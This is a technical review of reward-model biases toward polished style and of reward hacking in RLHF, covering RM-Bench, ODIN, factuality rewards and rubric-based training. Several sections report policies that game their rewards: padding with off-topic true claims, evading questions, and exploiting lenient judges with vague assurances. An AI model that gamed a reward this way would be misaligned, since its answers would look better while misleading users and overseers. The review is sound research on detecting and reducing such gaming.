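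GPT-4o then rewrote the answers, so that each exists as a short text, a detailed plain text and a detailed text with headings, lists and other formatting. A reward model compares every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one. The nine comparisons fall into three groups:

- **Easy:** the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
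- **Hard:** the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that scored answers only on how elaborate they were would get every Easy pair right and every Hard pair wrong. A model unaffected by style would be equally accurate in all three groups, so the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy is a better sign of style bias than Hard accuracy alone.

In one example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored a correct answer about Schrödinger's cat 4.48 and a wrong one 4.47. The wrong answer replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66.

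The benchmark's best-known finding from 2024 is that leading reward models got 46.6% of the Hard pairs right, below the 50% expected from guessing. The abstract gives this figure as an average over state-of-the-art models, but in the results it is the score of one model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best score overall. That model got 89.0% of the Easy pairs and 74.7% of the Normal pairs right. The 20 best models averaged 46.0% on Hard pairs, so the abstract's description is still nearly accurate.

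### Scores since 2024

That result is now out of date for the best models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report much higher scores for their own reward models, which have a single output and use only the Bradley–Terry loss. These are some of the percentages in their comparison:

| Reward model | Outputs | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
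| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | one | 83.9 | 73.2 | 56.9 | 27.0 |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | one | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 | 16.6 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | several | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 24.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | several | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | one | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | one | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
| The same, with 40 million pairs | one | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 |

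The two multi-output models have no clear advantage. Their gaps between Easy and Hard fall within the range of the older single-output models. The two Skywork-Reward-V2 models based on Llama 3.1 8B are far less affected by style, but the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model has the largest gap in the table. The comparison isn't controlled, because the models differ in size and training data. Small differences also mean little, since ArmoRM scored 55.8 on Hard pairs here but 50.1 in a table by Zhang and colleagues.

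A good score for a multi-output model would not prove that its correctness output measures only correctness. ArmoRM subtracts verbosity from its other scores, so its final reward could avoid favoring long answers even if its correctness output favors them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such penalties also cause errors, because a long correct answer can score lower than a short wrong one.

The Skywork results suggest that careful labels matter more than the number of outputs. Annotators had to use a search engine when a choice depended on facts, and language models then labelled many more pairs, using the human choices as examples. To test the human labelling, Liu, Zeng and colleagues started from a reward model that averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. Adding pairs that people had judged from the conversation and answers alone raised the average to 71.4. The average rose to 72.1 when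 annotators also had notes on what each request needed, and to 74.2 with the full procedure, which included search and other tools.

Reward models trained on ordinary data still have the old problem. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B and trained on an earlier Skywork dataset ranked 87.6% of the Easy pairs correctly, but only 42.4% of the Hard ones.

### The correctness output by itself

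Liu, Yao and colleagues also plotted the correctness scores of Nemotron-340B-Reward, NVIDIA's largest model in the table, against its verbosity scores for short and detailed answers. Right answers got clearly higher correctness scores only in the safety category, where one answer might refuse a harmful request and the other comply. In mathematics and programming, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. The correctness score often didn't reflect errors, although this doesn't prove that it reflected style instead.

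Zhang and colleagues published figures that can separate the two. They trained a multi-output model on the HelpSteer2 ratings and measured how much higher each output scored the right answer in RM-Bench pairs. For correctness, the average gap was 0.00 when the styles matched, −0.32 when the right answer was more elaborate and +0.32 when it was less elaborate. (They normalised the gaps, so these are not points on the rating scale.)

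If the effect of truth (*T*) and the effect of elaborate style (*D*) simply add up, the gap is *T* when the styles match, *T* + *D* when the right answer is more elaborate, and *T* − *D* when it is less elaborate. For this model's correctness output, *T* is 0.00 and *D* is −0.32. On average, then, errors did not change the correctness score, and plainer answers scored higher.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurement on a model that also learned from 40,000 overall choices. The same calculation for all five outputs gives:

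| Output | Truth (ratings only) | Elaborate style (ratings only) | Truth (ratings and choices) | Elaborate style (ratings and choices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.08 | −0.19 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Correctness | 0.00 | −0.32 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Coherence | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Complexity | 0.17 | 0.73 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Verbosity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.32 |

In the second model, the correctness output is higher for true answers and, on average, isn't affected by style. This improvement came from overall choices, the kind of label that separate ratings are supposed to improve on, and may simply be the result of more data. The output is still far from reliable on individual pairs. When the right and wrong answers have the same style, the gap between their correctness scores has a standard deviation of about 0.82. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the right answer gets the higher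 score in about 70% of these pairs.

The last row is a reason for caution. A verbosity output should give longer answers higher scores, but in one model length doesn't affect the score, and in the other longer answers score lower. Perhaps these outputs learned to measure verbosity poorly, or the table has a reversed sign or a mislabelled column. If the columns are mislabelled, the correctness figures may belong to another output.

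The RM-Bench pairs are also not perfectly matched. A summary leaves things out, so it may deserve a lower score than the detailed answer under NVIDIA's definition of correctness, and a summary of an incorrect answer could leave out the error.

### Looking for correctness in the hidden state

A probe tests what a reward model's hidden state contains without relying on the model's outputs. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built a benchmark, MRMBench, from such tests. They keep the reward model fixed and train a small linear classifier to predict a human label for each answer from the hidden state that the model uses to calculate its score. They then test the classifier on about 1,000 new answers. If it does well, the state contains information correlated with the label.

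The benchmark has six dimensions. Labels for harmlessness come from a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and the other five are the HelpSteer scales. An easy version merges the original scores into two labels, such as "incorrect" and "correct", and a hard version has three. Here are the results for one of the best models, GPM-Llama-3.1-8B, with a baseline built on the same language model and a smaller reward model, RM-Gemma-2B:

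| Dimension | GPM, two labels | Baseline, two labels | RM-Gemma, two labels | GPM, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9 | 80.4 | 54.5 | 87.3 |
| Helpfulness | 71.1 | 66.3 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| Correctness | 72.6 | 69.4 | 74.5 | 51.5 |
| Coherence | 69.9 | 67.0 | 72.5 | 68.6 |
| Complexity | 91.1 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 59.6 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 79.1 | 82.2 | 63.0 |

Taken at face value, the results show that probes recover complexity, harmlessness and verbosity well but correctness less well, especially with three labels. No reward model did well on every dimension. Huo and colleagues suggest that the training data may underrepresent some dimensions, or that current training methods may not balance them well.

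However, the two-label scores may be misleading. Several other models have scores almost identical to RM-Gemma-2B's, including 90.9% for complexity. The probe for RM-Gemma-2B also got 54.5% for harmlessness with two labels and 45.5% with three, which add up to 100%. This would happen if the probe gave every answer the same label, "harmful" with two labels and "harmless" with three. If the other RM-Gemma scores came about the same way, GPM's 72.6% for correctness is worse than always guessing the most common label, and its 91.1% for complexity is barely better.

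Huo and colleagues merged the labels partly to balance them, and they describe a split of about 42% to 58% for helpfulness, which does not fit this explanation. The share of each label in the test sets would show whether the explanation is right. Until those shares are known, harmlessness is the only dimension in the two-label version on which GPM's score is clearly better than guessing.

A probe that predicts correctness scores well might be detecting something else. Its labels come from HelpSteer, where one person scored every quality of an answer, so polish may have raised the correctness scores, and the probe could do well by detecting it. Correctness and helpfulness scores are also highly correlated in that dataset, so probes for both could depend on the same feature of the state. A developer could check whether the correctness probe relies on polish by training it on ordinary answers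 and testing it on right and wrong answers that are equally well written.

A probe also has its own weights, so it can find information in the state that the reward model's outputs never use. Nadaf's results show how hard it is to infer what a model uses from what is visible inside it. He estimated how much each component of two reward models contributed to the reward, then swapped the component's activity between a better and a worse answer to measure how much the reward changed. The rankings of components by estimated contribution and by measured change were almost unrelated in ArmoRM (a correlation of −0.03) and somewhat opposed in a single-output Skywork model (−0.26).

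### Do probe scores predict the trained policy?

Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 choices, using two language models of different sizes. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the same policy and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with those of the original model on each dimension. Reward models with higher probe scores tended to produce better policies, with a correlation above 0.8 for every dimension.

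For overall quality, the correlation was 0.89 with MRMBench scores, 0.78 with RM-Bench scores and 0.34 with RewardBench scores. With only ten reward models, the difference between 0.89 and 0.78 could easily be due to chance.

These results support using probes to choose between reward models, but they don't show that the dimensions are separate. The ten models differed mainly in size and in the amount of training data, and increasing either probably improves every dimension at once. The verbosity probe might therefore predict the policy's correctness just as well as the correctness probe does. A table comparing every probe score with every quality of the policy would show whether each probe predicts its own dimension best. Huo and colleagues had people check some of GPT-4's verdicts, but only on coherence, complexity and verbosity, so nobody confirmed that the policies judged more correct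 made fewer errors.

### A direct test

A developer can test this directly by changing one quality of an answer and recording how every output changes. The developer could use the same four versions as in the test of human raters (right or wrong, plain or polished). Across many questions, the correctness output should change when the explanation's correctness changes and stay the same when only the prose changes. A style output should do the reverse. If an output changes when only the other quality was altered, it is partly measuring that quality. The size of this change relative to the change in the intended output shows how serious the problem is.

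RM-Bench already contains some of the answers needed for this test. Its standard scores always compare a right answer with a wrong one, but a developer could instead compare two versions of the same right answer. The best pair to compare is the detailed plain version and the formatted version, because Liu, Yao and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove the formatting without changing the content. This comparison would test only formatting, so testing confidence and fluency would require new answers.

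About 300 questions would be enough to detect a fairly small leak. If the effect of polish has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across questions, the standard error of the average is about 0.05 points, so a leak of 0.15 points would be easy to detect.

To find the source of a leak, the developer could train four versions of the reward model on the same answers. Two would learn from ordinary ratings and two from correctness scores that experts had checked claim by claim. In each pair, one version would share a hidden state across all outputs, and the other would use a separate language model for correctness.

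If polish stops affecting the correctness score when the model is trained on the checked scores, the effect came from the raters. If it stops only when correctness has its own model, the shared hidden state is the likely cause. If the effect remains after both changes, the model has probably learned that polished answers are right more often. The developer would then need to add plain right answers and polished wrong ones to the training data until polish no longer predicts correctness.

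## What happens when a model is optimized against separated scores?

Training a policy can turn a small flaw in a reward model into a large one. Suppose each point of style adds 0.15 points to the correctness score. Among ordinary answers, that rarely changes which one ranks higher. But a policy can learn smoother writing much more easily than new facts, and a gain of two points in style would raise its correctness score by 0.3 without correcting any errors. Measuring how much this matters requires training policies, and few studies include a comparison policy trained in the same way on one overall score.

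### NVIDIA's training runs

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA released HelpSteer2 in 2024 and also trained several policies. Those in the table below all started from the same model, a version of Meta's Llama 3 70B trained on example conversations.

One run used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training a policy with a reward model. The reward was a weighted sum of helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Another run used direct preference optimization (DPO), which works without a reward model by making the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The better answer was the one that people had rated more helpful.

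NVIDIA measured correctness with a version of TruthfulQA that tests whether a model favours true options over false ones. It measured helpfulness with MT Bench, in which GPT-4 scores conversations out of 10.

| Training | TruthfulQA | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 7.96 |
| PPO on the weighted score | 0.56 | 8.13 |
| DPO on helpfulness ratings | 0.63 | 8.04 |
| The same, then DPO on pairs picked by the weighted score | 0.63 | 8.09 |

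PPO made the policy seem more helpful but lowered its TruthfulQA score, even though correctness had the largest weight in the reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that HelpSteer2 contains too few multiple-choice questions, so the policy drifted in a way that made it worse at answering them. They attribute DPO's gain to the close match between helpfulness and correctness ratings, since the more helpful answer in a pair is usually also the more correct one.

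In the run in the table's last row, the reward model scored ten answers to each request with the same weighted sum that PPO used, and DPO learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The TruthfulQA score did not fall, which contradicts the conclusion that separate scores did worse than an overall one. The runs also differed in their algorithms and requests, and NVIDIA did not run PPO on helpfulness alone, so the results cannot show what splitting the score contributed. The TruthfulQA score also comes from a multiple-choice test, so it does not show whether the PPO policy made more errors in the answers it wrote.

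### ODIN: an output that carries the length

Reward models tend to favour longer answers, so policies often learn to write them. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for everything else that makes people prefer an answer. The policy's reward comes only from the second output.

If *r*_Q is the quality output, *r*_L the length output and *L* the length of an answer, training combines three losses:

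1. A Bradley–Terry loss on *r*_Q + *r*_L, so that the two outputs together predict people's choices.
2. A length loss, |*ρ*(*r*_Q, *L*)| − *ρ*(*r*_L, *L*), where *ρ* is the correlation across a batch of answers. It reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality output has no correlation with length and the length output has a perfect one.
3. A loss that pushes the two outputs' weights to be perpendicular.

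The researchers trained ODIN and an ordinary model with a single output on the same 22,065 choices. The rank correlation between reward and length was 0.42 in the ordinary model and 0.01 in ODIN. Accuracy at predicting people's choices was barely different, at 70.1% for the ordinary model and 69.2% for ODIN.

ODIN still favoured long answers in some comparisons. It got 82.4% of pairs right when people had preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4% when they had preferred the shorter one, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for the ordinary model. The length loss works on answers to many requests at once, so, like ArmoRM's length correction, it can leave longer answers with an advantage on particular requests.

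The policies trained with ODIN were better by the researchers' measures. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the original model's. Among policies whose answers averaged at least 210 tokens (words or parts of words), those trained with ODIN did better than those trained with the ordinary reward model that gave equally long answers, even when the ordinary runs included a length penalty. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's answers at three matched lengths, but their guidelines covered criteria such as clarity, relevance and brevity and did not list truth separately. On TruthfulQA, the original model scored 32.7%, the ordinary policies 33.7% to 33.9%, and ODIN's policies about 34.6%, which is at most a slight sign of better accuracy.

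Length is unusually convenient for this method because a computer can count it exactly. For confidence, a developer would need style ratings, a model judge or a count of words such as "certainly" and "probably", and any of these would miss something. Suppose the measure correlates at 0.8 with the confident tone that sways raters. An output with no correlation to the measure could still correlate with the tone itself at up to

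√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.

A policy could then learn kinds of confidence that the measure overlooks, such as never mentioning a competing explanation.

Removing all correlation is also the wrong goal for confidence, because a good answer should sound sure of what is well established and unsure of what is not. If the developer forces the correlation between confidence and correctness to zero, the quality output may fail to reflect real differences in correctness. The method could still suit headings and bullet points, which are easy to count and are weak evidence of whether an answer is true.

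### Training on choices and ratings together

Removing length did not stop reward hacking in a later test by Zhang and colleagues. Their own reward model learns from overall choices and separate ratings at the same time, and they argue that each kind of label makes up for a weakness in the other. A choice records only which answer won, so a model can predict it from crude cues. Predicting five ratings requires a hidden state that distinguishes answers in finer detail, which the choice output can also use. Ratings are scarce, but the much larger supply of choices helps the shared hidden state separate good answers from bad ones, which improves the rating outputs.

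They also offer a proof that a high choice score guarantees a certain level on the ratings:

average rating ≥ *c* × choice score − *ε*

Here *c* and *ε* are constants. The proof assumes that answers people choose also tend to have higher ratings overall, which seems reasonable. But the proof concerns the average of all the ratings, and a high average is a poor guarantee of correctness. For example, a fluent wrong answer rated 2 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness, and 4 each for coherence, complexity and verbosity averages 3.0. A plain right answer rated 3, 4, 3, 1 and 1, in the same order, averages 2.4.

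The experiments are more informative than the proof. Zhang and colleagues trained small reward models on one collection of answers, then trained policies against these models using requests from another dataset, Unified-Feedback. A larger reward model, trained on Unified-Feedback, served as the "gold" standard of quality. If the small model's reward rises while the gold score falls, that is a sign of reward hacking.

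They tested PPO and also best-of-*n*, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. As *n* grows, the reward model has more chances to pick an answer that it overrates. They increased *n* from 1 to 405 and measured the pressure as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which goes from 0 to about 5. The results below come from curves, so they show only the direction of the gold score:

| Reward model | PPO | Best-of-*n* |
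|---|---|---|
| ODIN | fell | rose modestly |
| GRM, which also learns to generate text | rose | fell |
| Separate choice and rating models, combined | rose steadily | rose, but did worse than a choice model alone |
| Joint model | rose more than the others | rose more than the others |

The third row shows the risk of simply adding a weak set of separate scores to a strong overall score. In best-of-*n*, combining the poorly trained rating model with the choice model gave worse results than using the choice model alone.

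The joint model worked about as well when the policy's reward was the choice output alone as when the reward also included the ratings. So separate ratings can help train a reward model even if the policy only receives an overall score. The paper credits the shared hidden state, though the joint model's extra training data may again explain some of the gain.

Zhang and colleagues also found that, on familiar requests, a choice-only model's gold score rose and then declined under PPO, while the joint model's kept rising. On unfamiliar requests, however, the choice-only model showed no clear reward hacking once they replaced the 2-billion-parameter base model with a 7-billion-parameter one, so the risk may be smaller for stronger reward models. Another limitation is that the gold standard is a model of overall preferences, which may itself reward persuasive errors, and nobody checked whether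 the policies' answers were true.

### A separate reward for facts

Fine-Grained RLHF (2023) combined rewards learned from several types of human feedback, including feedback on factual errors. More recent methods can check an answer's claims automatically during training. These checks make it harder for a policy to raise its factuality score through good prose, but it can still raise the score in other ways.

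The most obvious way for a policy to raise its factual precision (the share of its claims that are true) is to say less. An answer with one true claim gets the same perfect score as an answer with 50 true claims, and is much easier to write. A policy can also change the subject. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports this from early experiments at Meta. Asked who Leon Wildes was, the policy said that he was an immigration attorney, claimed that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

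Their reward therefore has three terms:

reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μB*

*T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number that a language model judges to be supported by web search results. The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. *B* is 1 if a model judge rates the answer as better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights *λ* and *μ* set how much the detail term and the comparison count.

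Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with different versions of this reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's answer to the original model's:

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
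| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and comparison (*μ* = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone did not make these answers less detailed, although Chen and colleagues warn of this effect. The "+ 1" in the first term may have prevented it. They included it to avoid division by zero, but it also penalizes very short answers. An answer consisting of one true claim scores 0.5, while one consisting of ten scores 0.91. Detail did fall in the step before reinforcement learning, from 23.5 to 17.5 supported claims per answer, when they trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten answers.

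Off-topic answers were the bigger problem. Rewarding detail as well as precision improved both, but the win rate fell to 36.9%, and the researchers found that the policy was adding true, general statements that had little to do with the question. The comparison term, which is effectively an overall score, largely fixed this. The best result here therefore came from combining one specific score with one general one.

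A small overall term can't always keep a worse answer from scoring higher, though. Suppose the evasive answer about Wildes makes 42 claims, 40 of them supported. With *λ* at 0.01, it earns about 0.97 for precision and detail. An answer that is really about him, with six supported claims out of eight, earns 0.69. Even if only the second answer gets the extra 0.1 for being better than the reference, its total is still lower, at 0.79. The term worked in practice, perhaps because few of the policy's answers differed so much in precision.

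Chen and colleagues did not train a policy on the comparison term alone, so the table doesn't show how accurate the policy would have been with only an overall score. They also did no human evaluation and used the same checking method for training and testing, though with different models. Some of the gain in precision may therefore come from claims that this method accepts too easily.

Other factuality rewards need similar additions. The reward in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a general preference score to keep answers readable, and a penalty for length.

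### When the reward is a checklist

Developers can also train a policy on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for each request, like those in HealthBench. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that a model judge marks as met. A policy can exploit both the judge's errors and whatever the rubric leaves out.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models then checked the judges' verdicts. Among the criteria that the training judge had started to mark as met since the previous check, the researchers counted those that all three panel members rejected.

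This share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. In about a third of the false credits, the answer met only part of a criterion. In another third, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or didn't state. In the rest, the answer was on topic but did not make the required point.

Vague answers can also earn a reward. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "Vacuous Credit" for cases in which a judge gives a high score to empty assurances, generic safety advice or defensive qualifications when the required content is missing. A policy trained on such scores could learn to tell every patient to consult a doctor instead of naming the right treatment.

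A better judge does not solve the second problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of requests when comparing answers with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

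A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on errors and other things to avoid. For the winter question, an answer could earn full credit for naming the Earth's tilt even if it also wrongly blamed the Earth's orbit. After training, answers were longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, since they did not change the balance of the criteria and train again.

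The usual weighted sum adds to the problem because an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. One remedy is to group criteria and give an answer credit only if it meets every criterion in the group, similar to the correctness threshold described earlier.

Developers can watch for both judge errors and gaps in the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one, and counts the criteria that only the training judge marks as met. This catches the training judge's errors, but a stronger judge using the same rubric will still miss harmful content that no criterion mentions. Finding that content requires an evaluation without the rubric, preferably with a separate fact check.

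### Counting the bad sentences too

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed the reward to cover everything in the answer. Their reward, FORK, combines recall, the usual weighted share of criteria that the answer meets, with precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both true and necessary. A sentence counts as necessary if it contributes enough to meeting the criteria. Each criterion has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, so if four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter of the credit.

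FORK then takes a weighted harmonic mean:

reward = (1 + *β*²) × precision × recall / (*β*² × precision + recall)

If *β* is 1, recall and precision count equally. A padded answer with a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.2 scores 0.33, while a tighter one with a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.55 scores 0.57. An ordinary average would rank the padded answer higher, at 0.60 to 0.575.

On a set of medical questions, the policy trained with the standard rubric reward beat the original model in only 10.6% of comparisons, while the policy trained with FORK won 68.0%. On HealthBench, the win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. The policy met a similar share of the criteria as before, in much shorter answers. GPT-5.4 judged these comparisons rather than experts, but the gains are large.

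FORK still depends on the rubric to decide what is necessary. If the rubric's author did not think of a warning that a patient needs, FORK may count that warning as padding. The candidate training judges also agreed only moderately with stronger models about what was necessary, though they agreed more closely about factual correctness.

Ryu and colleagues also trained a policy on a single overall verdict. A model judge compared the policy's answer with one from the original model, and the reward was 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. This is close to the comparison that most of the other studies lack, although the judge was still instructed to consider the rubric, necessity and factual correctness. The researchers describe FORK's results as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other method they tested was better on both rubric coverage and overall quality. The policy trained on the single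 verdict could still have done better on one of the two.
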